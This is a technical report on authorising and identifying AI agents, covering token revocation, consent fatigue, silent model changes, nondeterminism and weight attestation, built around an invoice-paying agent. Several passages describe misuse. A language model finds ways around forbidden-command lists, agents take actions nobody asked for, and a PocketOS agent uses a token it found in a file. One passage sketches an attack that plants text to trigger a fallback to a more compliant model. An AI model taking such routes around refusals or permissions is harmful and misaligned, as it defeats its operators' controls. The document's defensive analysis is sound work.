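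Permission limits also depend on good rules. One study in Rashidi's review collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code and had a language model look for ways around them. Depending on the kind of workaround, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists failed. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, but it also blocks some legitimate work, as the AgentDojo result shows.

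Agents also take harmless-looking actions that nobody requested. Rashidi cites a measured rate of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts and finds that none of the reviewed papers on access control addresses the problem. If the actions are within the agent's permissions, the gateway will allow them.

### Withdrawing access

Disabling the invoice agent in the identity provider stops new tokens, but those it already has may work until they expire. In the worst case, the agent received one just before the company decided to stop it. The number of calls it can still make is its rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. At two calls a second:

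| Token lifetime | Calls after the decision to revoke |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 × 300 = 600 |
| 60 minutes | 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 |
| 1 day | 2 × 86,400 = 172,800 |
| 120 days | 2 × 10,368,000 = 20,736,000 |

If the decision comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is half of each figure. The last row is realistic, because members of the OpenID Foundation group have seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents to use. The group recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations.

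Shorter lifetimes make the agent depend more on the identity provider. With five-minute tokens, the invoice agent needs a new one at least 12 times an hour, and it stops working soon after the provider goes offline. Short lifetimes also don't prevent all serious damage, since even 600 payments could cause it and the PocketOS agent needed only one call. A short lifetime might still have helped PocketOS, because a token left in a file would probably have expired before the agent found it.

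Token introspection is one faster way to stop an agent. Before accepting a token, the finance system checks with the authorisation server that it is still valid. Revocation can then take effect on the agent's next call, but each payment requires an extra network request.

The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events between systems. When an administrator disables the invoice agent, the identity provider can send the finance system a signed message that names the agent and reports the change. The finance system checks the signature and rejects the agent's remaining tokens. This works only if the finance system subscribes to these messages and acts on them. Otherwise, it will accept the tokens until they expire.

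A company that already has a gateway can change the policy there, and the gateway will refuse the next call even if the token has not expired. This works only for calls that go through the gateway.

All these methods work best when the agent has its own identity, because disabling a login it shares with the clerk would lock out the clerk too.

Permissions can become outdated even when nothing has gone wrong. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may still be valid after the agent has finished its task or the clerk has changed the instructions. PORTICO, a research system in Rashidi's review, cancels an agent's permission as soon as the agent completes the part of a task that requires it. The invoice agent, for example, could lose access to a supplier's record once it has paid the bill.

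None of these methods reverses a payment. Railway's 48-hour delay leaves time to correct a mistake that the access rules allowed.

### Asking a person

Some decisions are hard to write as rules, such as whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine. The gateway can hold these calls until a person reviews them, but there can quickly be too many to review. At two calls a second, the invoice agent makes 7,200 calls an hour. If the gateway sends 1% of them to the clerk, the clerk has to answer 72 requests an hour, more than one a minute.

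NIST compares the resulting consent fatigue to a known login attack, in which an attacker who already has an employee's password triggers repeated sign-in notifications until the employee approves one to make them stop. The attack shows that people do approve requests they should refuse, but not how often they would approve a harmful request from an agent. That rate could be higher than for the login attack, because most of an agent's requests are genuine and refusing them interrupts the person's own work.

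Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The study found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. A busy developer would understandably choose unrestricted access.

Like South, the OpenID Foundation prefers policies that people set in advance. For the remaining requests, Surapani and colleagues suggest giving the clerk not just an "Allow" button but also the documents that led to the request, and options to reduce the amount or approve the payment only once. Without the last option, a tired clerk may choose "always allow", which turns one approval into a standing permission.

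MCP lets a server ask the user for information during a task, and NIST warns that this could be used to collect passwords. MCP's specification advises against using the feature to request sensitive information.

### The case against model binding

Model binding means making a credential valid only while a stated model version produces the agent's decisions. The main argument against it is that the controls above limit harm whichever model is running. A €500 limit applies however reliable the model is, even if the provider replaces it overnight. The company can enforce the limit without any information from the provider.

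The evidence so far supports this argument well. In the aiAuthZ tests, the models' refusal rates varied widely, but the gateway blocked the dangerous calls from all of them. At PocketOS, everyone knew which model the agent was using, and the token would have worked with any other model. The OpenID Foundation says that even a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would be unsafe with excessive permissions. A company that still gives its agents shared, long-lived keys should fix that before considering model binding.

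The argument is weaker for decisions that the rules leave to the model. Suppose the policy allows payments of up to €500 to any known supplier. A model that misreads bills could pay the wrong supplier many times, and the gateway would approve every payment. Kodathala says the gateway cannot prevent poor decisions that are authorised. The company may also have set the €500 limit after months of watching one model handle bills correctly. If the provider then changes the model behind the alias, the limit stays the same, but the company has no record of how well the new model reads bills.

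## Why a model version is harder to identify than a software service

The invoice agent's harness is comparatively easy to identify. SPIRE can check the digest of the harness's container image on the machine where it runs, and the digest identifies the image's exact bytes. To change the code, an engineer has to build a new image, which has a new digest and goes through the company's own tests and approvals before deployment. If one release has filed payments correctly for six months, a credential tied to its digest is good evidence that the same code is still making the requests.

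A company can't identify a hosted model's version the way it identifies a software service, because it has no file to hash, its node agent can't inspect the provider's servers, and the provider decides when to change what it serves. Having the file would not fully solve the problem, because the same weights can behave differently from one call to the next.

### What the harness can check from its side of the network

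When the harness calls the model, it gets back text and a field that names the model, but no proof of which weights produced the text.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether public information could fill this gap. It scored nine companies that sell API access to their own models, using 29 questions about versioning, change logs, retirement and safety documents. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, and seven publish quantitative safety results. None publishes anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model answering a call is the one described in the safety documents. Scores averaged 44% of the maximum 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

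One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The main finding still looks solid, because the researchers searched for counterexamples wherever every provider scored zero. But the scorecard measures disclosure, so it does not show how often providers change a model without telling anyone.

A company might instead rent an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, from a separate hosting firm. The company could hash the published file, but the host may be running an altered copy. Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts and found that they disclosed too little about changes such as quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

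Customers have some control over which model names their agents use. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in May 2026 the company let administrators manage lists of permitted models. Such a list could stop a developer from moving the invoice agent to an untested model, but it could not stop OpenAI from changing which model a permitted name refers to.

### Names that move

Providers offer some model names that are supposed to stay on one version and others that move between versions. The table draws on OpenAI's changelog and *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, and Google's and Microsoft's documentation.

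| Provider | Name meant to stay on one version | Name that moves | At retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | chat-latest | Calls stop working |
| Anthropic | Any full model ID, such as claude-opus-4-8 | Short names for older models, such as claude-sonnet-4-5 | Each ID has its own retirement schedule |
| Google (Gemini API) | A "stable" name, such as gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-flash-latest | Google sometimes routes calls to a newer model |
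| Microsoft Azure | A deployment that opts out of upgrades | A deployment that upgrades automatically | The first returns errors, and the second moves to another version |

OpenAI released chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and had updated it three times by 6 August. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe one of these updates, which changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on 28 May but kept the model's name the same. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

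Google can route calls for a stable model name to a different model. It writes that stable models "usually don't change" and gives gemini-3.5-flash as its example. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated that model and began routing calls for it to gemini-3.6-flash. On the same day, it began routing calls for gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released only eight weeks earlier, to gemini-3.8-flash. If the invoice agent had used either name, it would have started getting answers from a different model without any change by the company. Google Cloud, a separate platform, typically returns an error when a customer requests a retired model, which would stop the agent but alert the company.

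Azure lets the customer choose whether a deployment upgrades when Microsoft sets a new default version, upgrades only when its current version retires, or never upgrades and eventually stops working. Microsoft announces a new default at least two weeks in advance, and the customer can look up a deployment's current version at any time.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version or is an alias that can later point to a different one. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, but Anthropic states that it is a fixed snapshot and calls the opposite belief a common misconception. The two are easy to confuse because claude-sonnet-4-5, which has the same format, is an alias. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its full model IDs with the 4.6 generation. If two researchers who study versioning can misread such a name, a finance system that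 receives it in a token is unlikely to interpret it correctly without a list from the provider.

Fixed names also expire. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. It may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice. A company that uses a fixed name therefore has time to test a replacement, but can't keep the old model indefinitely.

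### Routers and fallbacks

Some services choose a model for each prompt instead of having the customer choose a single model. Azure's model router, for example, is itself a trained model that sends each prompt to whichever model it rates as suitable. By default, it picks the cheapest model whose expected quality is close to the best available. If that model is unavailable, the router redirects the request to another.

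Microsoft adds new models to the router's current version, "2025-11-18", without changing the version identifier. By November 2026, Microsoft's *model-router* listed more than 40 models under that version, one of them dated 26 October 2026. A company can restrict the router to models it has approved, and the restriction also applies when a model is unavailable. The company would then know which few models could answer the invoice agent's calls, but not which one would answer a given call until it was made.

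Safety systems can also change which model answers a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a classifier, a separate program that screens requests, which can decline a request to one of the company's newer models. An API customer can opt in to having another model answer instead. The response names the model that answered and marks where the switch happened. For about an hour afterwards, the API can send later turns of the conversation directly to the second model.

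Claude's apps switch models by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. If the invoice agent used this kind of fallback, a supplier's bill could affect which model read it, and a bill for laboratory chemicals might do so by accident.

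An attacker might trigger a switch between models on purpose. When a request to one of its Fable models looks like offensive hacking, Anthropic currently sends it to Opus 4.8, which refused far fewer attacks than Fable 5 in the aiAuthZ tests. An attacker could therefore try to plant text that triggers the switch, followed by instructions that Opus 4.8 is more likely to carry out. This is only a possibility, since the tests were small and Opus 4.8 might refuse these particular instructions. A company can avoid the risk by leaving fallback off, in which case the agent receives a refusal.

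Switches like this have already complicated benchmark results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes a case from *Agents' Last Exam*, which tests agents on long tasks. The benchmark's evaluators reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event rather than in the response. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

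OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar safeguard in Codex, in which automated monitors send some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. The name of the model that answered appears in the request logs.

A harness can at least detect these switches if it checks for them. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records which model produced each response, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. The invoice agent's harness could do the same. But the finance system receives only the agent's token and request, so it would have no record of the switch unless the harness reported it.

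### Copyable weights and self-reported names

A workload proves its identity with a private key that other programs do not have. A model has no equivalent, because its weights are a file, and anyone who obtains the file can run the same model on many machines at once. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no one can ensure that a running copy is the only one without tying it to particular hardware.

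Training a secret into the weights would not help identify a model, because every copy of the file would contain the secret and an attacker might persuade the model to reveal it. Something outside the model, such as the provider or the machine that loaded the file, therefore has to confirm its identity. Copying matters most for open-weight models. A company like Anthropic keeps its weights private, so an impostor would have to steal them to run a copy.

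Asking a model for its name does not reliably identify it either, because the answer is generated text that depends on the training data and the prompt. A model may give its predecessor's name because that name was common in its training data. A dishonest host could also run a cheap model and prompt it to claim to be an expensive one.

The model field in an API response is better evidence, because the provider's ordinary software writes it. An honest provider has little reason to get it wrong, and the field will reveal most cases of routing and fallback. But it is still the provider's own statement, and the harness cannot independently check it.

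### Equal weights do not mean equal behaviour

Even if the company received a reliable hash of the weights with every reply, it could only use the hash to check whether the weights had changed. The company cares about whether the model still reads bills as well as it did during testing.

Some changes alter the hash but barely affect the model's behaviour. Quantisation rewrites nearly the whole file, but a well-quantised model might give the same answer on almost every bill. A new prompt or tool affects behaviour without changing the hash. The company can also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job. If the adapter is in a separate file, a hash of the original weights does not cover it.

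The provider's serving software can also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but says its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change. It says such an update is the most likely cause if a customer notices unexpected differences.

According to its changelog, OpenAI changed the software that runs GPT-5.2 in February 2026, making it about 40% faster with the same weights. This may not have visibly affected the answers. In March, OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the model can process, and said that some customers might see better results. If the invoice agent had used GPT-5.4 to read scanned bills, its accuracy could have changed that day without a new model name.

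Mistakes in serving can be much more disruptive. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. One sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong servers, and another inserted stray characters into the output. Customers were still calling the same API under the same name.

### The same model can give different answers

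A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

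In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, and the result of a long addition depends on the order of its steps. With three significant digits, for example:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.01

A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations, which can slightly change the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may differ.

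*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) summarises experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that output varies with GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size when models use 16-bit numbers, as providers commonly do, and that 32-bit numbers remove most of this variation. Engineers have also built serving software that produces bit-for-bit identical output across runs. Both remedies require more computing time or memory, so this randomness is partly a choice providers make to save money.

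Small differences also matter for agents because each action affects the next prompt. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with agents that answer questions by searching for information. Ten runs of the same task produced between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, and agents that varied more were more likely to fail. The invoice agent has more tools than a search agent, so that figure may not apply to it. Some variation would be harmless, such as whether the agent looks up the purchase order before or after the supplier.

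*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time when nothing has changed, so a failed test does not prove that the provider replaced the model. In an experiment by Chishti and colleagues, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one of them the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change by the provider, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness is at least as good an explanation.

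With enough samples, a company can still often distinguish a real change in a model from random variation in its outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how much token probabilities vary across hardware and batch sizes. It concludes that differences between models' benchmark scores more likely come from the models' underlying probabilities, or from the length of their answers, than from this variation.

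### Measured changes under the same name

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart through the same API name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. OpenAI may point that name to updated versions, so a new model is a plausible cause. Two tests can't show when the change happened or whether there was more than one.

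*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) covers many more services. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 API endpoints from 10 providers for over four months and ran a statistical test on the token probabilities in the replies. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. They asked two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, about the changes. Both declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

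Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same because anyone can download a fixed copy. This count does not show that open-weight models change more often than closed ones, because that depends on how many of the 189 endpoints served open-weight models. The researchers call undisclosed changes pervasive, which seems a little strong given that about 85% of the endpoints showed no change. But a company that runs an agent for several years would have good reason to expect at least one undisclosed change.

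In the best-known study of this kind, now mostly of historical interest, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They found that the share of its code that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%. This is a strict test, since a few extra characters of formatting are enough to stop good code from running. The study compared two versions, although Chishti and colleagues describe the drop as happening without any version change. The result matters mainly to customers who used the general name "gpt-4" and moved from one version to the other without choosing to.

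The 2023 study also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again. The rates were 2.8% and 7.0%, far too small to explain a fall from 52% to 10%. Judging smaller changes requires such a baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that none of the earlier studies it reviews states how small a change its method could detect.

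### Counting an agent's configurations

If weights alone don't determine behaviour, a full description of the agent has to include everything that does:

agent configuration = (weights, serving settings, prompt, tools, harness)

Suppose that over a year the company can choose from 3 sets of weights, 2 serving settings, 4 versions of the prompt and 5 sets of tools, all with the same harness. The number of possible configurations is:

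3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 1 = 120

A second release of the harness would double the number of combinations to 240. The company would use only a few of them, but it could not assume that a test of one applies to the others. Testing the original 120 on 200 old bills each would take 24,000 tests.

| What the credential names | Different values | Configurations that share each value |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 3 | 40 |
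| Weights and serving settings (the model version) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 20 |
| Weights, serving settings and prompt | 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 | 5 |
| Everything | 120 | 1 |

A credential that names only the weights would be the same for 40 different configurations of the agent. If the container image includes the prompt and the tool list, the image's digest covers the prompt, the tool list and the harness, so the company needs information from the provider only about the weights and the serving settings.

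Customers can't control some of those settings, so the true number of configurations is probably larger. In July 2026, Google deprecated temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k. A customer who can no longer set the temperature may not know if the provider changes it.

Giving an agent a new identity after every change also has a drawback, because correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt then creates a new agent with no record of past performance. Abraham and Bucknall propose a less rigid rule for deciding when a provider should disclose or retest a change. The rule depends on whether the model's capabilities changed, whether its behaviour drifted, and which component the provider modified. It fits the company's concerns better than comparing hashes, but somebody has to measure the behaviour and choose the thresholds.

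### One label for a task with many calls

A configuration like this describes an agent at one moment. A long task may not have a single configuration. Suppose a provider is introducing a new model version and sends 10% of calls to it at random. The invoice agent makes 20 calls to process a bill. The chance that all of them go to the old version is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

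The chance that at least one call reaches the new version is therefore:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If a provider sends 10% of calls to a new model version, a label naming only the old version would be false for 88% of 20-call tasks. A label naming only the new version would almost always be false too, because on average only two of the 20 calls go to it. If the provider sends only 1% of calls to the new version, the chance that a task reaches it is 18% for a 20-call task and 87% for a 200-call task.

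These figures assume that the provider chooses a version separately for each call. If it instead chose once per conversation, only 10% of tasks would use the new version, and each task would have one accurate label. Anthropic's fallback is between these two cases, because a conversation can start on one model and switch partway through, after which it usually stays on the second.

An access token is badly suited to recording which model versions an agent used. The authorisation server issues it before the agent makes most of its calls, so the server would have to predict which versions will answer. The harness can make a more accurate record by logging the model field in each response, and could then send the finance system the list of versions that contributed to a payment. Even so, a single call could decide the outcome. If the new version misread the supplier's account number on call 3,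 the payment could go to the wrong account even if the old version handled the other 19 calls perfectly.

### Ordinary cloud services change too

A sceptic could reply that companies already depend on many services that change without notice. The finance system may be a cloud product that its vendor updates every week. The bank's payment interface and the company's mail service also change, and nobody makes access tokens valid only for a particular version of them.

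Customers generally can't inspect an outside vendor's servers or verify which release is running, whether or not the service uses a language model. This is a good objection to much of the case for treating models differently. Chishti and colleagues respond that ordinary services typically publish version numbers and operate under service-level agreements. That is only partly convincing, since model providers publish version names too. Anthropic also promises to keep a model ID on the same weights for the ID's lifetime, which is a stronger commitment than many web services make.

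Customers can test an ordinary software service against its specification, but the provider of a model gives no complete description of how it should behave. A bank's documentation can state exactly what a request to pay €4,200 does, so if the bank moves €42,000 instead, both sides can see that it made a mistake. No document lists a model's correct response to every bill that a supplier might send, including bills with smudged figures, unusual discounts or hidden instructions.

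A company can write a partial specification of its own. Chishti and colleagues propose "production contracts", which are measurable rules for a particular use, such as correct formatting in every output and a 95% pass rate on a set of coding tasks. They tested this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins remained stable across the versions, but several newer models failed tasks that required a particular data format. The trial was small and the researchers did much of it by hand, but it suggests that a newer model can be worse at one job, which an average score across many jobs could hide.

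The model also differs from the invoice agent's other services in that it chooses the payee, the amount and the next tool to call, while the bank's interface only carries out the payment. A change to the mail service may alter the format of the bills the agent receives, but a change to the model replaces the part of the system that decides how to use the agent's permissions.

Language models lack a full specification, as do some other software services. A fraud-scoring service, for example, may rely on a trained model, and its vendor may retrain that model without telling customers. But such a service typically returns a score, and the customer's code determines what happens at each score. An agent's model can choose any tool the harness offers, in any order, with inputs it writes itself.

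How much this matters depends on how the company builds the agent. Suppose the model only copies the amount from a bill, and ordinary code compares it with the purchase order and rejects the bill if they differ. The company could reasonably treat that model like any other cloud service. If the model also decides which suppliers are genuine and which discrepancies to ignore, the company is relying on judgement that it can test only on examples.

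## Proving which weights are loaded with signatures and hardware attestation

Suppose the company has tested a model on 200 old bills, is satisfied with the results, and now wants evidence that the invoice agent is using the same weights. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a weight file since its developer signed it, and hardware attestation can show which file a machine has loaded. Both are easiest to use with an open-weight model on machines the company owns or rents, so we will assume that setup for now.

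### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how one signature can cover the weights and the files that go with them, such as the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). Signing and checking work as follows:

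1. The developer's signing tool computes a hash of every file.
2. The tool lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature separately, so the model files stay unchanged.
4. The company downloads the model and checks the signature with the developer's public key.
5. The company's software hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.
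6. It loads the model only if every hash matches.

A simplified manifest might look like this:

```
model.safetensors    sha256:7be1...
config.json          sha256:02c9...
tokenizer.json       sha256:e54a...
```

The company also has to decide whose signature it will accept, because an attacker can sign a malicious file. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account instead of a long-lived key. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a public log records each signature and nobody can delete the entries. A developer who watches the log can notice a signature that somebody else made in their name.

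Some large libraries of AI models have started to use the format. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signing claims about a model as well as its files. Training claims list the data, code and settings that produced the model. Release claims include the file format, malware scan results and the permissions the model needs. Each claim contains the digest of the file it describes, so nobody can attach it to a different file. Before deployment, a gate checks the claims and allows, quarantines or blocks the file. For example, it would quarantine an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code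 during loading. This position paper includes a plan for experiments but no results yet.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files. The signer's claims may still be false, and the model may misread bills. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger.

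A signature on a file also does not show what a server is running. An operator could verify the signed file and then load a different one. Signing the server's output does not solve this by itself. Sokolov (2026) points out in an IETF draft on records of automated decisions that a signature shows which key the software held but does not identify the software.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets one machine prove to another what software it has loaded. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the process using the roles that the IETF has defined for it:

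| Role | Task | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The machine that runs the model |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | A checking service that the company runs |
| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to make a decision | The identity provider, and through it the finance system |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
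| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The company's engineers |

Ordinary software cannot reliably report its own state, because an attacker who controls the machine can change both the software and its report. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor produces the report instead. SPIRE relies on the host's operating system to describe a process, but evidence from a TEE can be reliable even if an attacker controls that operating system.

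Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine:

1. As the virtual machine starts, a trusted component hashes its initial contents. This hash is the launch measurement.
2. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system cannot read.
3. When software inside the virtual machine asks for a report, the processor produces one with the launch measurement and a small field that the software can fill.
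4. Another trusted component checks the report and signs it with a key tied to the hardware.
5. The verifier checks the signature against Intel's certificates and compares the measurement with the reference value.

Large models also need GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU signs its own report, which covers its firmware and settings.

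The launch measurement does not cover weights that the machine loads after it starts. Imamura solves this by using an open-source inference server (the software that runs the model). The launch measurement and a log of files loaded later identify the server's code. The server then hashes the weights and puts the digest in the report. The company can trust the digest because it can inspect the code that computed it.

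### From a weight digest to a payment

The company could use these parts to connect the weights it tested to a payment. One possible design is:

1. The company tests the model and records the digest of its weights. It also records the expected measurement of the virtual machine that contains the inference server. These are the reference values.
2. The virtual machine starts, and the processor measures it. The inference server obtains the GPU's report and uses an encrypted connection to the GPU.
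3. The server copies the weights into protected memory and hashes that copy.
4. The server creates a temporary key pair and gets a nonce, a random number for one use, from the verifier. It puts a hash of the nonce, the weight digest, the GPU's report and the temporary public key into the free field of its own report.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
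6. If everything matches, a key service sends the server a key for signing its replies. It encrypts this key with the temporary public key, so only this virtual machine can read it.
7. The identity provider uses the verifier's result to issue a five-minute access token to the harness.
8. The inference server signs each reply from the model. The harness sends the finance system the token, the payment request and the signed reply.
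9. The finance system checks the token, finds the weight digest on its list of approved models, and confirms that the signed reply contains the same payee and amount as the request.

The token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
  "aud":   "https://finance.example.com",
  "sub":   "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp":   1796472300,
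  "ai_model_hash": { "alg": "SHA-256", "hash": "7be1..." },
  "reply_key":     "<fingerprint of the reply-signing key>"
}
```

The name "ai_model_hash" comes from *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), a draft that defines claims for attesting agents. The "reply_key" claim is invented for this example.

### Where the chain can break

Each link depends on the ones before it, and most have a known weakness:

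| Link | What could go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values | The company approves a file that contains a backdoor | Check who signed the file, and test that exact copy |
| Virtual machine | It loads unapproved software after the launch measurement | Keep a protected log of the files it opens |
| GPU | The host attaches a GPU that is not in confidential mode | Require a valid GPU report |
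| Weight file | The host changes the file after the server has hashed it | Hash the copy in protected memory |
| Loaded model | The server switches to another model after the report | Record every load, and ask for new reports |
| Report | An attacker sends an old report | Use a new nonce each time |
| Harness to server | The harness sends the bill to a different model | Check signed replies |
| Access token | The token outlives a change of model | Keep its lifetime short |

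The gap between the harness and the inference server is a particular problem. Without signed replies, the harness could hold a token that names the approved model but send every bill to a cheaper one. Even if the server signs its replies, the harness still writes the prompt, so it could let another model choose the payment and then ask the approved model to repeat the result, which the server would sign.

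The company can avoid this by running the harness inside the same virtual machine, so that the measurement covers it too. If that is impractical, the server could sign a hash of each prompt along with the reply, and an auditor could later compare the prompt with the bill. The auditor would have to do this for every call in the task.

A protected log can reveal a model that somebody swaps in after the measurement. TDX has registers that software can add to but not overwrite. If H is a hash function, ‖ means joining two values, and A is the digest of the approved weights, loading the approved model changes the register from r₀ to:

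r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ A)

If the server then loads another model with digest B, the register becomes:

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ B)

Loading A again would not bring back r₁, so the next report would reveal the switch. This works only if the measured software records every load, including loads of adapters. The company also has to request a new report, because an old one shows only the register's value at the time it was made. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) recommends that high-stakes services be able to demand fresh attestation for each decision.

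### What confidential inference costs

Hashing a model's weights can take longer than producing the attestation evidence. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built an attestation system on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. In a test with a single question to Llama 3.1 8B, attestation increased the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Hashing took 27.2 seconds of this, and producing the processor's and GPU's evidence took less than one second. In a session of 50 questions, attestation increased the total time by only about 13%, because the system hashed the model only once.

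The model's files take up about 15 GB, so the system hashed roughly 0.55 GB a second. At that rate, a model of 1,000 GB would take:

1,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, suggests hashing each layer of a large model separately and combining the results in a tree. For four layers with hashes h₁ to h₄, the final digest would be:

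H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

Several processors can hash different layers at once, and the digest still changes if anyone alters one layer.

Confidential mode also slows down the model's ordinary work. The two main sets of measurements give quite different results:

| Hardware | Model or software | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral 7B | First token 22% later, throughput 15% lower |
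| One H100 | Qwen3 30B | First token 28% later, throughput 17% lower |
| One B200 | Unpatched software with unfavourable settings | About 35–39% overhead |
| One B200 | Patched software | Under 1% overhead |
| Four B200s | MiniMax M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% overhead |
| Eight B200s | The same model | About 3% overhead |

The H100 figures come from tests on a machine in Google's cloud, reported in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper gives throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as percentages of the slower, confidential speed. The table shows the drop as a percentage of the ordinary speed.

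Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain why the slowdown from confidential mode on the newer B200 depends so much on software. The GPU calculates as fast as it does in normal mode, but every command it receives has to pass through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode when commands were sent one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when the whole step was recorded in advance and sent as one unit. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and published unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.

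The performance penalty also depends on the workload. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that it shrank on NVIDIA's H200 as batches and inputs grew. The slowdown would rarely matter for the invoice agent, which can wait an extra second for a reply. A provider with millions of customers might care much more about losing even 3% of its capacity.

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offer machines with confidential GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues write that AI companies are exploring confidential virtual machines, and cite a 2025 research report by Anthropic and Pattern Labs. But customers of model APIs have benefited little so far. In March 2026, Sharif wrote that no production system signed each answer in a way that tied it to a specific model version and its training data.

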